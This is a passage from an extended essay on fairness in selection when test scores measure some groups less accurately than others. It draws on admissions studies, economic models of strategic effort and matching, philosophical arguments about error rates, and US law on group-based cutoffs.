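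The most direct evidence on unequal noise comes from one of the eight. *How Test Optional Policies in College Admissions Disproportionately Harm High Achieving Applicants* (Sacerdote, Staiger and Tine, 2025) studies applications to Dartmouth before and after it made tests optional. Under the optional policy, 46 percent of applicants withheld their scores. The researchers could see about a fifth of the withheld scores, because some students had sent them on the day of the test and later asked the college to ignore them.

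Among less advantaged applicants with scores of 1420 or more, 10.2 percent of those who reported their scores got in, compared with 2.9 percent of those who withheld them. For more advantaged applicants, reporting made much less difference. Reporting also helped applicants more if their high school had sent Dartmouth ten or fewer applications in the four years of data. The model predicts this if admissions readers can already interpret transcripts from familiar schools but need test scores for applicants from other schools.

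Many of these applicants seem to have withheld good scores by mistake. About half of applicants who scored between 1400 and 1440 reported their scores, whatever their background. The others probably withheld theirs because the median for enrolled students was 1520. But admissions officers considered scores in the context of applicants' backgrounds. When tests were compulsory, 8.0 percent of less advantaged applicants in that range got in, compared with 3.8 percent of other applicants in the range.

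Applicants who withheld a score may also have had weaker essays or letters, so the difference in admission rates probably overstates the effect of reporting somewhat. The make-up of the enrolled class hardly changed under the optional policy, so the policy did not shut out disadvantaged students as a group. Sacerdote and colleagues think lower-scoring disadvantaged students took some of the places that higher-scoring ones lost. The policy may have done most of its harm by making the college worse at choosing among disadvantaged students.

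National data fit this reading. *Test-Optional College Admissions* (Avery, Shi and Magouirk, 2025) uses records from the largest American application platform for 2018 to 2021. Underrepresented students did not apply to elite colleges at higher rates once tests became optional, but these colleges did enroll more students with high grades and lower scores, especially those who came from poorer families or whose parents had not been to college. EconoFact, in a fact check of the Dartmouth findings, cites research finding that test-optional policies increased diversity at 100 private universities. An earlier review of pre-pandemic studies found only a limited effect.

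Colleges also differ in how much they lose without a test. At Dartmouth, test scores alone explained 22 percent of the variation in first-year grades, and high school grades alone explained 9 percent. Joyce, Afrouzi Khosroshahi and colleagues (2026), in *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at a Public University System*, found the opposite at a system that admits most applicants. There, a one-standard-deviation difference in high school grades predicted graduation within six years four to six times as well as a one-standard-deviation difference in SAT scores.

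Better predictions may not lead to much better decisions, either. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing the Role of Standardized Tests in University Admissions*, examined more than 13,000 applications to a master's program in public policy. Scores on the GRE, a test for graduate applicants, substantially improved predictions of first-year grades. But if the program already made full use of transcripts and other materials, adding GRE scores would have raised the average grades of admitted students by only 0.03 points. Most decisions stayed the same, and those that changed mostly involved choices between similar applicants. The average effect can be small even when a small group is affected more, and the Dartmouth results suggest that the applicants who gain most from a test are a minority whose transcripts are hard to interpret.

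### Why a college might choose to know less

A college that thinks a test is misleading can require it and then give it little weight, so it is puzzling that any college would choose not to see applicants' scores. Dessein, Frankel and Kartik (2023), in *Test-Optional Admissions*, suggest that colleges make this choice to avoid criticism. In their model, a college is worse off whenever it makes a decision that the public would oppose given the same information.

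Suppose a college wants to admit every good fencer, but the public would accept only those with average scores or better. If scores are compulsory, each low-scoring fencer the college admits could cause a scandal. If the college makes scores optional and treats a missing score as a very high one, no fencer submits a score. The public then knows only that the fencers' scores are average as a group, so it doesn't object to admitting any of them. It is right about the group's average, but it can't tell which fencers it would have rejected.

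This policy helps applicants whom the college favors more than the public does and hurts those whom it favors less. However, many colleges promise not to penalize applicants for a missing score. If a college has to treat everyone who withholds a score as average for applicants with similar files, it can end up worse off than if it required tests, particularly when public pressure is weak. Dessein and colleagues use this result to discuss why Dartmouth and Johns Hopkins went back to requiring scores.

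They also show that banning affirmative action can lead a college to ignore tests altogether if the group it wants to favor has lower scores. There are competing explanations for why colleges drop tests, such as wanting to report higher average scores in published rankings. All of these explanations imply that a college's decision to drop a test is weak evidence that the test measures anyone badly.

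### Candidates nobody tries

A selector learns how scores relate to true quality by watching how the selected candidates turn out. Under the expected-quality rule, the college gains 133 new records a year from the precisely measured group and 67 from the noisily measured group, and it never learns how 63 of the latter's 100 qualified applicants would have done. If a shortage of past cases caused the noise, that shortage continues. Garg and colleagues had the same gap in their research because they could see college grades only for students who had enrolled.

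As in the California data, the college's records also make its scores look less accurate than they are, because they cover only people who were admitted. Among all applicants in the noisily measured group, scores explain 50 percent of the variation in true quality, but among those admitted, they explain about 13 percent. For the precisely measured group, the figures are 90 and 63 percent. A college that looked only at its own students could conclude that scores for the noisily measured group were almost worthless, and stop using them.

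Cohen and colleagues point out that a shared standard lets in more unskilled people from the noisily measured group, so more of that group's hires will lose their jobs. The employer may then draw another wrong conclusion, that the group is less able. Lower expectations lead to fewer hires, which leave the employer with less evidence that could correct the mistake.

Cohen and colleagues show that an employer can estimate how noisy a test is without selecting anyone, by giving it to each candidate twice and counting how often the results disagree. If each test is wrong 10 percent of the time, the two results disagree for 18 percent of candidates. If the error rate is 30 percent, they disagree for 42 percent. But this method misses any error that both tests share, which only later performance can reveal.

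A selector has to try some of the people it would normally reject in order to learn about them. Cai and colleagues suggest checking a small random sample of applicants to find out what a check reveals. If a college gave ten of its 200 places to random members of the noisily measured group, it would learn about the whole range of scores, but average quality would fall by about 0.05. Taking the next ten people on that group's list would lower average quality by only about 0.002, but the college would learn only about applicants close to the cutoff. Equal opportunity would give the group 137 places instead of 67, which would double the number of records. If the college used those records to improve its scores, better selection in later years could make up for some of the lost quality.

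## What happens when candidates and later selectors respond?

So far, every applicant's true quality has been fixed and one college has made one decision. Real applicants choose how hard to work, and they can apply to several colleges. Employers also draw conclusions from whom a college admits. Each of these responses can change which group gains or loses from unequal noise.

### Competing for a place

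Emelianov, Gast and Loiseau (2022), in *Fairness in Selection Problems with Strategic Candidates*, treat selection as a contest. Each applicant chooses a level of effort, which sets the average of their true quality, and luck then moves their true quality up or down. The college sees a noisy score. It also sees the effort itself, for instance in the list of courses an applicant has taken. It combines the two into an estimate of true quality and admits the applicants with the highest estimates. An applicant's expected payoff is

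reward × chance of admission − cost × effort² ÷ 2

Suppose the college again has 200 places for two groups of 1,000 applicants, with score reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, and luck has a standard deviation of 1. The cost of effort is 1 for both groups. If the reward is also 1, the outcome resembles the one for a fixed pool of applicants. The precisely measured group works slightly harder and gets 139 places, and the noisily measured group gets 61.

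If the reward is 12.5, which would justify an effort of 5 if success were certain, the noisily measured group gets practically all 200 places. With a reward this high, applicants either compete seriously or give up. Those who compete aim above the cutoff, and their remaining risk is that a bad score will bring their estimate below it. This risk is smaller for the noisily measured group because the college gives noisy scores little weight and relies more on effort. An applicant whose effort is half a point above the cutoff has a 76 percent chance of admission in that group and a 70 percent chance in the other.

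Applicants from the precisely measured group stop competing when the cutoff reaches 3.69, but those from the noisily measured group continue until it reaches 3.88. Competition pushes the cutoff to 3.88. At that point, about 242 applicants from the noisily measured group make a large effort and 200 of them get in, while nearly everyone else makes very little effort.

This reverses the fixed-pool result because the serious contenders are now above the cutoff. In a fixed pool, most applicants are far below a selective college's cutoff and need a high estimate to reach it, so a group whose estimates bunch together does badly. Once candidates have worked their way above the cutoff, bunching helps them by making it less likely that a low estimate will exclude them.

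The advantage disappears if effort costs the groups different amounts. For large rewards, the cutoff at which a group gives up is roughly

√(2 × reward ÷ cost)

Noise changes this only slightly. If effort costs the noisily measured group 10 percent more, that group gives up at 3.67, before the other group does, and the precisely measured group takes nearly every place. Emelianov and colleagues proved that once the reward is large enough, the group with higher costs is under-represented, however small the difference in costs and whatever the noise. They suggest that precisely measured groups are often not under-represented in practice because the other group usually also faces higher costs, such as the price of preparatory courses.

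The result for equal costs also depends on the college seeing effort directly. Emelianov and colleagues argue that a college that can't see effort would select on raw scores, which are more spread out for the noisily measured group. Most of their results then reverse. With equal costs and a large reward, the noisily measured group gives up first. So the contest overturns the fixed-pool result under either rule.

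Applicants also might never settle into these patterns. In simulations where all applicants responded to the previous year's cutoff, both groups worked harder each year until first one and then the other gave up, and the cycle began again. Average effort over the cycle was well above the level the theory predicts. When applicants responded to the average of all past years, their efforts settled at that level.

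The reversal depends on the cutoff. Emelianov and colleagues adapted an older model by the economists Shelly Lundberg and Richard Startz, in which employers hire everyone and pay each person a wage equal to their expected quality. In that older model, the group with noisier scores works less and earns less, because employers give its scores less weight, so extra effort raises its pay less.

### What quotas do to effort

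Demographic parity ends competition between groups but creates a separate contest within each one. It therefore need not reduce effort, although critics of affirmative action often argue that such policies do so by weakening competition. In the example with equal costs and a reward of 12.5, about 121 people from the noisily measured group now compete for 100 places, and 136 from the precisely measured group compete for the other 100. The first group's total effort falls by half, while the second group's rises from almost none to about as much as the first's. The average true quality of the class falls only from 4.76 to 4.74.

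Parity can lower quality much more when effort is more burdensome for one group than the other. If effort is twice as burdensome for one group, the groups are equally large, and the college admits a tenth of applicants, then parity lowers average quality by about 15 percent in the limit of very large rewards.

But parity can also raise quality. Suppose the group that can improve more easily makes up only a tenth of applicants and the college admits 30 percent. Without parity, members of this group can all get in by working just hard enough to beat the others, who give up early. Parity makes them compete with one another for fewer places, and average quality rises by about 4 percent. When applicants' quality is fixed, no quota can improve on the expected-quality rule.

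Celis, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Costs of Perceived Bias in Fair Selection*, reach a similar conclusion about effort from a model without noise. Their groups differ in how much they expect to gain from being selected, perhaps because one group expects lower pay afterward. Suppose the value of a place ranges evenly from 0 to 1 in one group and from 0 to 0.9 in the other, and effort alone determines who gets in. With 200 places for 2,000 applicants, the effort needed to get in settles at 0.853. Only people who value a place at least that much make that effort, 147 from the first group and 53 from the second.

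If the college admits a tenth of each group separately, the standard rises to 0.90 for the first group and falls to 0.81 for the second. Average effort across the first group falls from 0.126 to 0.090, and across the second it rises from 0.045 to 0.081. The average effort of those admitted hardly changes.

Separate selection rates make the disadvantaged group work harder on average at a selective college, where a lower standard persuades many more people to try. But the lower standard also lets each of them do less. If the college admitted 70 percent of applicants, the second effect would be larger, and the group's average effort would fall slightly, from 0.194 to 0.189. Celis and colleagues state that average effort rises, without limiting the claim to selective colleges.

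They also fit the model to the 2024 entrance exam for India's elite engineering institutes, in which 29 percent of male candidates and 19 percent of female candidates qualified. The fit implies that women value qualifying about 88 percent as much as men do. This figure is based on the assumption that the whole gap comes from perceived value, so it can't show that perceived value is the cause.

Evidence about how real students respond is scarce. Akhtari, Bau and Laliberté (2019) noted that affirmative action is widespread, but that few studies had examined whether it affects students before college.

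### When effort improves only the score

Effort can also make applicants look better without making them better, as coaching for a test may do. Si and Zhou (2026), in *Pitfall of Precision in Noisy Signaling*, study a selector who can approve any number of people. Stronger applicants can raise their scores more easily, but effort doesn't improve anyone's true quality. More precise scores reduce lucky passes and unlucky failures, but they also make approval more certain for someone who puts in the effort to raise their score, which draws in more weak applicants.

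When scores are already very precise, making them more precise removes few random errors, so the second effect dominates and the selector ends up worse off. In one of the paper's examples, quality is spread evenly from 5 to 15, and only people above 11 are worth approving. As noise vanishes, everyone above about 7.8 makes the effort and passes. The selector approves 72 percent of applicants, and about 45 percent of those approved are below 11. It gets only about a third of the benefit it would get from approving everyone above 11 and no one else.

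When two equally good groups both have very precise scores, the group with slightly noisier scores has a lower approval rate and a lower average payoff. But if the selector could invite one more application from either group, it would choose the group with noisier scores, because fewer of that group's weak members try to look strong. A group can therefore be at a disadvantage when the selector judges applications and at an advantage when it recruits them, and an auditor who looked at only one stage would miss this.

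The problem disappears if the selector can commit in advance to a standard high enough to deter everyone below 11. Without that commitment, the selector is tempted to lower the standard after applicants have put in their effort, and applicants know this. Competition for a fixed number of places can have the same effect as a commitment. Si and Zhou show that when two people compete for one job, the better one gets it as noise approaches zero. The problem is therefore a greater danger for a lender that can approve anyone than for a college with 200 places.

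### Employers who know how the college selects

An employer's later hiring decisions may undo the effect of a college's fairness policy. *Downstream Effects of Affirmative Action* (Kannan, Roth and Ziani, 2019) models a college that admits students by a noisy exam and gives them noisy grades. An employer then estimates each graduate's true quality from their grade, their group and their admission to the college, and hires everyone whose estimate is above a fixed bar.

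The exam is equally accurate for both groups, but true quality has a different average or spread in each. Even if the college uses one cutoff for everyone, the admitted students from the two groups differ in true quality. A rational employer therefore requires higher grades from the group with the lower average.

Unequal noise has the same effect when the groups are equally good. Suppose the example college has its original fixed pool of applicants and gives grades with a noise standard deviation of 1, and an employer's bar is a true quality of 1.5. Each pair in the table lists the precisely measured group first.

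| Admissions rule | Qualified people admitted, out of 100 | Lowest grade that gets a job | Qualified people hired, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected quality | 88 and 37 | 1.5 and 1.75 | 53 and 20 |
| Equal opportunity | 57 and 57 | −0.4 and 2.1 | 56 and 23 |

Equal opportunity in admissions leaves the hiring gap exactly as wide as before. The employer knows that the college now admits only the top scorers from the precisely measured group, who average 1.86, and many more people from the other group, who average 1.13. The employer therefore hires nearly everyone admitted from the first group, whatever their grades, but requires excellent grades from the second.

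Kannan and colleagues look for policies that would prevent this. They want the employer to treat graduates with the same grade alike, whatever their group. They also want equal opportunity across both stages, by which they mean that people with the same true quality have the same chance of ending up with the job. That is stricter than equal true positive rates, since it has to hold at every level of quality. What the college can achieve depends on its exam and its grades:

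| College's policy | Same hiring standard for both groups? | Equal opportunity across both stages? |
|---|---|---|
| Exam without error, one cutoff at or above the employer's bar | Yes | Yes |
| Noisy exam, no grades, one very high cutoff | Yes | Yes |
| Noisy exam, informative grades, one employer with a known bar | Yes, with the right cutoff for each group | Not at the same time, if the groups differ only in their averages |
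| Noisy exam, informative grades, employers with a range of bars | No | No, unless the college admits nobody |

In the first two cases, the employer treats admission as sufficient proof and hires everyone who gets into the college. Several top business schools already use the second approach, withholding grades. But it works only if the average admitted student from each group is above the employer's bar. If the example college followed equal opportunity in admissions and withheld grades, an employer with a bar of 1.5 would hire every graduate from the precisely measured group and none from the other. An employer with a bar of 1.1 would hire everyone, so the equal opportunity in admissions would extend to jobs.

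The third policy moves the example college away from equal opportunity. The college would have to admit even fewer people from the noisily measured group than the 67 it admits under the expected-quality rule for the employer with a bar of 1.5 to require the same grade from both groups.

The proofs cover groups whose true quality is distributed differently, but not groups that are equally good and differ only in how noisy their scores are. They also assume that college doesn't change students' quality and that employers care only about expected quality. An employer who wanted a diverse workforce, or who didn't know the college's admissions rule, might not undo the college's policy.

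### Several colleges judging the same people

Noise in scores gives a second chance to applicants who can try more than one college. If two colleges score the same applicants with independent errors, the correlation between their scores within a group equals the reliability of those scores, which is 0.9 in the precisely measured group and 0.5 in the other. A precisely measured applicant rejected by one college will probably be rejected by the other too, while a noisily measured applicant may well be accepted.

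Castera, Loiseau and Pradelski study how this affects groups in *Correlation of rankings in matching markets* (2022, revised December 2025). They call a college's ranking "fair" if every group appears at every level of it in proportion to its share of applicants. This is demographic parity, not equal opportunity as defined earlier. They prove that even when every college's ranking is fair in this sense, members of the group that colleges agree about less are less likely to be left without a place.

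Suppose the two colleges each have 200 places and use standardized scores, and half of the 2,000 applicants prefer each college. About 137 people from each group get into their first choice. But 224 people from the noisily measured group get in somewhere, compared with 176 from the precisely measured group, and an auditor who checked each college's ranking separately would miss this gap.

The second chance also especially helps strong applicants. With standardized scores, an applicant with a true quality of 2 from the group with less accurate scores has a 79 percent chance of admission to a single college with 400 places, and an 89 percent chance of getting into at least one of two colleges with 200 places each.

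If both colleges instead follow the expected-quality rule, the second chance offsets only part of the noisily measured group's disadvantage. The group gets 177 of the 400 places, compared with 166 at the single large college.

More agreement between colleges can help some applicants. If the colleges' scores for the noisily measured group also had a correlation of 0.9, more people would clear both cutoffs and fewer would clear at least one, so each college would have to lower its cutoff to fill its places. With standardized scores, about 157 people from each group would then get their first choice, up from 137. Castera and colleagues proved that when colleges agree more about any group, a larger share of applicants in every group get their first choice, but more members of the group they agree more about are left without a place.

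The proofs of these results hold for any two colleges, and for more than two if the colleges are equally large and equally popular. In simulations with three unequal colleges, a condition the proofs rely on failed in 38 of 324 cases, but only slightly.

Colleges also disagree for reasons other than noise. In Chile's school system, children get priority at a school that a sibling attends, and in 2023 this applied to 21.3 percent of economically disadvantaged students and 15.6 percent of others. Priority at one school makes a child's ranks at different schools less alike, so the disadvantaged group benefits from lower agreement between schools as well as from the priority itself.

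Applicants can lose the second chance when colleges share scoring software. Suppose both colleges used the same program to score applicants from unfamiliar high schools, and so made identical errors about the noisily measured group, while each college's own readers still judged the other group separately. With standardized scores, the noisily measured group would then get about 177 of the 400 places instead of 224, even though its scores at each college would be as accurate as before.

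## Is it right, and is it lawful, to set different cutoffs because accuracy differs?

Under equal opportunity, the college with 200 places rejects an applicant from the precisely measured group whose expected quality is 1.4 and admits one from the noisily measured group whose expected quality is 0.8. The rejected applicant has a 65 percent chance of being qualified, compared with 25 percent for the admitted one. The expected-quality rule would reverse that choice, but it admits a much smaller share of the qualified applicants in the noisily measured group than in the other. Each rule gives someone a plausible complaint, and philosophers disagree about which complaint is sound. When the groups are races, American law forbids both rules in most admissions and employment testing.

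### Why qualified people might be owed equal chances

Under the expected-quality rule, a very strong applicant from the group with less accurate scores is much less likely to get in than an equally strong applicant from the other group. Cole argued that the institution should bear the consequences of its poor information.

The philosopher John Broome holds that fairness requires equal treatment of people with equal claims to a good. When there isn't enough for everyone, a lottery can at least give them equal chances. Rastogi and Joachims defend equal-opportunity ranking on this ground, as a fair lottery between groups of qualified people.

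The comparison works for groups but not for individuals. In the example of 12,000 applicants, the model gives 90 qualified members of the precisely measured group a 1 percent chance of being qualified. By the time the staff have found 500 qualified applicants, they have read the files of 46 percent of that group's qualified members with high predictions, but none of the files of those 90. A real lottery would have given each of those 90 a 42 percent chance of being read.

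Broome's standard also doesn't account for how much good the selector does. *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes him as writing that fairness is perfectly achieved if all the candidates get the same amount, even if they get "none at all." A college could therefore meet the standard by rejecting everyone. The reasons for filling the places well must come from something other than fairness, and a college has to weigh them against it.

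Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, objects that the lottery comparison assumes knowledge the selector doesn't have. Suppose the organizer of a caving trip knows that 150 people are short enough to go but has room for only 120. Each of the 150 should have the same one-in-five chance of being left out, and a lottery that favored women would plainly be unfair. But an organizer who can only guess people's heights can't hold a lottery among those who are short enough, and can equalize their chances only by treating some people differently even though the evidence about them is equal.

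That is true, but a college chooses a rule as well as individual applicants, and it can estimate in advance what share of each group's qualified members it would admit under that rule. Equal chances are still possible, though Long's objection shows that they have a drawback here that they don't have in an ordinary lottery.

Lazar and Stone (2023), in *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, think a prediction can be unjust apart from any decision based on it. On their principle, a model is just only if nobody could improve its performance for systematically disadvantaged groups without a disproportionate decline for advantaged ones. They argue that researchers and engineers have long treated better-off people as the norm, for example in medical research and camera design, so the resulting tools work worse for everyone else and help perpetuate existing injustice.

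A second test for the noisily measured group would make the college's scores more accurate for that group and no less accurate for the other. If the group is disadvantaged and the college could afford the test, the college fails this principle. Setting different cutoffs would not help it pass, because the failure lies in the scores. The principle also doesn't help groups that are badly measured but well off, such as the rich California students whose college grades were poorly predicted by the SAT alone.

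### What applicants have reason to want

In the main argument, Long asks whether people in the group with the higher error rate have any reason to wish they belonged to the other group. In Long's example, a teacher grades two sections of a course, and 20 percent of the Bs in each section should have been As.

| | Papers that deserve an A | Bs given | Bs given wrongly | A papers that get a B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
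| Section 1 | 20 | 10 | 2 | 10% |
| Section 2 | 10 | 20 | 4 | 40% |

An A student in section 2 who gets a B can complain about the mistake. But Long argues that this student has no reason to prefer section 1, where the same teacher would have graded the paper the same way. Long concludes that if nobody has a reason to prefer the other group, nobody has a complaint about unfairness between groups.

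If the teacher grades identical papers alike, the error rates can differ only because more of the A papers in section 2 are borderline. The example therefore resembles the earlier case, where a test is equally accurate for groups with different averages. Long was writing about false positives in predictions of rearrest for groups with different rearrest rates, but says similar arguments apply to false negatives.

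The argument's first premise is false when the groups' scores differ only in noise. Under the expected-quality rule, applicants whose true quality is above about 0.7, roughly the top quarter, would have a better chance of admission in the precisely measured group. That includes every qualified applicant, so qualified members of the noisily measured group have a reason to wish they were in the other one.

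Whether an applicant has such a reason depends on what the applicant knows. For each kind of knowledge, a different rule makes group membership irrelevant to the applicant's chances:

| What applicants know about themselves | Rule under which their group makes no difference |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Demographic parity |
| Their score | Raw score |
| Their expected quality | Expected quality |
| That they are qualified | Equal opportunity |

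Much of the moral dispute is about which people to compare. Critics of equal opportunity compare people about whom the selector has equally good evidence, and supporters compare people who are in fact qualified. Broome's principle can't settle this, because it doesn't specify whether a claim to a place comes from true quality or from evidence of it. Under all four rules, applicants who knew their exact true quality would generally care which group they belonged to, because changing the cutoff doesn't make noisy scores more accurate.

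One point in favor of the critics' comparison is that a college can act only on what it knows. It would be odd to blame it for overlooking people whom nobody could have recognized. But what a college knows depends partly on what it has tried to find out, so the critics' case is weaker when the college could have obtained better information.

### Are unequal error rates evidence of unfairness?

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) describes a case where two groups are equally qualified and only the accuracy of the predictions differs. Each person is randomly given a coin labeled with its chance of landing heads and randomly assigned to one of two rooms. An algorithm reads the label and predicts heads if the chance is above one half.

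| | Coins | People whose coins land heads | Share of them predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room A | 12 with a 75% chance, 8 with a 12.5% chance | 10 of 20 | 90% |
| Room B | 10 with a 60% chance, 10 with a 40% chance | 10 of 20 | 60% |

Hedden argues that the algorithm is perfectly fair because it ignores the rooms and uses the best possible evidence. Yet it violates equal opportunity, demographic parity and every other statistical standard Hedden considers except calibration. Therefore, none of the standards it violates can be necessary for fairness.

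The case is harder to judge when something valuable depends on the predictions. Suppose there are 12 prizes, useful only to people whose coins will land heads. If the prizes go to the people most likely to get heads, all 12 go to room A, where nine would be useful, and the ten people in room B whose coins will land heads get none. Giving about five prizes to room A and seven to room B would give everyone who could use a prize the same chance of getting one, about 40 percent, and about eight of the prizes would be useful. Hedden expects no unfairness even with payoffs attached. Lazar and Stone agree about the original case, but think the game starts to seem unfair if it is repeated with benefits and burdens, and more so if one group is already disadvantaged.

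The coins also differ from college applicants in that nobody could know more about a coin toss than the coin's true chance, whereas an applicant's true quality is already a fact that a better test could reveal. *People are not coins* (Hertweck, 2023) summarizes a related reply to Hedden, which is that a label on someone's own coin is information about that person alone, but most predictive models use data about other people who resemble the person being judged, and such predictions may have to meet different standards.

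Hedden also describes a version in which people's traits replace the coins, but people are still assigned to rooms at random, so the room never explains why someone is hard to predict. At the college, group membership is part of the explanation. On Hedden's own account, unfairness depends on whether group membership causes or explains how someone is treated. The coin example therefore doesn't show that the college's selection is fair, though it does refute the claim that unequal true positive rates are unfair in themselves.

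Hedden's conclusion is also only about predictions, and Hedden mentions different thresholds for different groups as one possible way to deal with injustice elsewhere in society. Lippert-Rasmussen goes further in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, arguing that even calibration isn't necessary, since people don't ordinarily think a hiring process is biased merely because it lacks calibration. Lippert-Rasmussen is also open in principle to correcting unequal error rates afterward.

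Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, explain why error rates are poor evidence of how a selector treats people. In their view, fair treatment means holding everyone to the same standard, so fairness depends on the borderline cases, but error rates also depend on people far from the border. If two groups have the same average risk but the predictions are more spread out in one, a single standard will generally produce different error rates. An auditor who sees only this difference can't tell whether the selector used a harsher cutoff for one group or had better information about one of them.

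This argument applies fully when only noise differs. But Corbett-Davies and Goel describe how a single standard can hide discrimination. A bank could judge minority applicants by their neighborhood and ignore their incomes and credit histories. If people in each neighborhood default at similar rates whatever their race, the scores will be calibrated, but the bank will still refuse creditworthy people who live in risky areas. Inexperience can have the same effect. A college that did not read the noisily measured group's letters would also have calibrated estimates, but it would reject more of that group's qualified members. A single standard is therefore weak evidence of fairness unless the selector has made a reasonable effort to learn about both groups.

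Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, proposes another warning sign, which is that the ratio of false positive rate to false negative rate differs between groups. A selector who tolerates many wrongful rejections in one group to avoid a few wrongful acceptances, but does the opposite in another, may be giving unequal weight to the interests of the groups' members. Hellman treats such a difference as a reason to investigate and to spend money on better data, not as proof of unfairness.

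| Rule | Ratio, precisely measured group | Ratio, noisily measured group |
|---|---|---|
| Expected quality | 0.42 | 0.05 |
| Demographic parity | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Equal opportunity | 0.02 | 0.21 |

At the college, Hellman's warning sign appears under the expected-quality rule and, in the opposite direction, under equal opportunity. The ratios match under demographic parity because each group then has exactly as many places as qualified applicants, so every unqualified person admitted takes a place from a qualified member of the same group. With a different number of places, the ratios would not match. The measure is therefore a reason for a college to look into its scores, but not a particular reason to choose equal opportunity.

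Hellman also doubts that unequal accuracy by itself wrongs a group. In her example, an exam measures women's knowledge more accurately than men's, and its errors give some unprepared men good grades. If readers of the grades don't know who is a man, well-prepared men and women both lose the ability to stand out. The complaint is then that everyone deserves a better exam. This argument doesn't cover errors that also give well-prepared men bad grades. Even under the raw-score rule, which ignores group membership, the strongest members of the less accurately measured group have worse chances than equally strong members of the other group.

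### How much more should one group's errors count?

Long accepts different cutoffs in some cases. Long thinks a selector should set cutoffs by weighing the harm of each kind of mistake, so they can differ if mistakes are worse for members of one group. Being held in jail before trial, for example, may do more damage to Black defendants and their communities.

Under equal opportunity, the last person the college admits from the precisely measured group has about a 70 percent chance of being qualified, and the last from the noisily measured group has about a 24 percent chance. A college that wanted to find qualified students would accept that difference only if finding one in the noisily measured group were worth about three times as much as finding one in the other group. It would have to be worth 1.1 times as much if half of all applicants were qualified, and about 10 times as much if 1 percent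 were.

There are reasons to give some extra weight to the group with less accurate scores. A college place may make a bigger difference to someone from a school that rarely sends anyone to college. Long also points out that the harm of each mistake can grow as mistakes become more common in a community, and younger students might stop applying if they saw the best of their predecessors rejected. But the weight these reasons justify may not match the weight that equal opportunity requires. A college that relies on them should choose the weight first and accept whatever true positive rates result.

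Long also argues that if unequal error rates were unfair in themselves, there would always be some reason to equalize them, and that in some cases there is none. For example, if a government paid a benefit to people at high risk of rearrest, equalizing false positive rates would mean holding Black people to a stricter standard. Similarly, if scores were noisier for richer students, equal opportunity would usually take places from poorer students. Supporters can reply that qualified rich students have done nothing to deserve worse chances either. Those who find the result unacceptable are probably more concerned about disadvantage than accuracy.

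### Judging people through their group

Group-specific cutoffs judge people by their group, as critics often object, but so does the expected-quality rule. Under that rule, an applicant who scores 1.5 gets into the college if they belong to the precisely measured group but not if they belong to the noisily measured group. If the groups' averages also differed, the rule would mark down everyone in the lower-average group, however good their own record. Of the rules considered here, only the raw-score rule ignores group membership.

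In *Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, Hinsch describes an employer who hesitates to promote an ambitious young woman because women leave such jobs more often than men for family reasons. She can fairly ask the employer not to judge her by her group. Hinsch thinks the problem is less that the employer uses probabilities than that they are based on so little information. If the employer learned about her own plans, it would have little need for the statistic.

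Ignoring group membership can also harm people. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that in one Florida county, women with a COMPAS risk score of seven reoffended about as often as men with a score of five. A court that used the same cutoff for both would jail some women who were less dangerous than men it released. Using group membership to correct a known error that hurts someone seems easier to defend than using it to discount a good record, although the same formula can do both.

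*Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) proposes distinguishing good evidence from bad by whether it would still be informative if the relevant injustices had never happened. Camera footage of a crime passes this test, and a policing algorithm's prediction fails it. If a group's transcripts are hard to interpret because its schools were segregated or poorly funded, discounting its members' scores fails too. Hellman similarly worries about "compounding injustice," in which an institution treats people worse because of an earlier wrong done to them. But *Evidence Without Injustice* is mainly about evidence used to punish people, and a college rejection is not a punishment.

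A college can avoid part of the problem by judging a score's reliability from the applicant's file instead of the applicant's group. It could discount scores according to how many past applicants it has seen from the same high school, or how many graded courses a transcript lists. A member of the noisily measured group with a full transcript from a familiar school would then face no discount. An applicant whose file contains little information would still face one, but because of that lack of information rather than group membership.

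### Who should put the measurement right?

Several philosophers and computer scientists who disagree about error rates agree that selectors should get better information. Di Bello and Gong (2023) treat the richness of information as central to fairness and give equal error rates relatively little weight. They also caution that a model that uses more details about each person can become less reliable when it has too few cases to learn from, which is a serious limit for a small group.

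*Tracking and Improving Information in the Service of Fairness* (2019) proves that adding information without losing any can both benefit the selector and reduce disparity. It concludes that missing information about a group is sometimes to blame for the losses that come with a fairness rule. *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* (2021) reaches a similar view from lending data, where collecting more information could raise creditworthy people's chances of a loan much as affirmative action does.

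Long also accepts that people can complain if a selector exposes them to more risk of error than necessary. Hellman is more doubtful that anyone has a right to the best available test. Few selectors could afford to meet a strict version of that right, but a duty to make cheap improvements is easier to accept. The college could retest about a third of the noisily measured group and get nearly all the benefit of retesting everyone in it.

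Others besides the selector could often improve measurement too. A state could fund advanced courses, a testing company could revise a question that confuses students still learning English, and a high school could explain its grades. Hedden compares the choice of cutoffs to the choice of what to do about a congestion charge that hurts poor drivers. The best solution may be to keep the charge and cut poor people's taxes, but if a tax cut is politically impossible, exempting poor drivers may be the next best option. Similarly, different cutoffs can be a reasonable substitute for better measurement when others have failed to provide it.

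Lazar and Stone hold powerful organizations to a higher standard and consider a gap worse when its cause is more objectionable. By that reasoning, a rich university that has ignored certain schools for decades owes more than a small employer hiring its first applicant from one of them. The university should pay for the extra tests itself, because changing only its cutoffs would leave most of the burden on rejected applicants from the other group.

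### American law

In the 1980s, the US federal employment service ran a large program of group-based score adjustment. It compared job seekers' test results with those of others in their own racial group before referring them to employers. In 1989, a National Research Council committee defended score adjustments partly with an argument close to the one for equal opportunity, that an imperfect test screened out capable minority workers more often than equally capable White workers.

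Under the Civil Rights Act of 1991, employers selecting people for jobs or promotions may not adjust scores, "use different cutoff scores for, or otherwise alter the results of" employment-related tests on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The ban makes no exception for tests that are less accurate for one group. Its wording also covers the expected-quality rule, because Kelley's formula adjusts scores by group. It is less clear whether a program that ranks résumés counts as a test, but the general ban on treating applicants differently by race or sex would still apply.

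Employers may respond to noisy scores in ways that treat everyone alike. In 2001 a federal appeals court upheld Chicago's use of banding, which treats firefighters' exam scores as tied when they are close together. The court reasoned that banding removes meaningless distinctions and isn't a racial adjustment. An employer could choose among tied candidates by a further test or a lottery.

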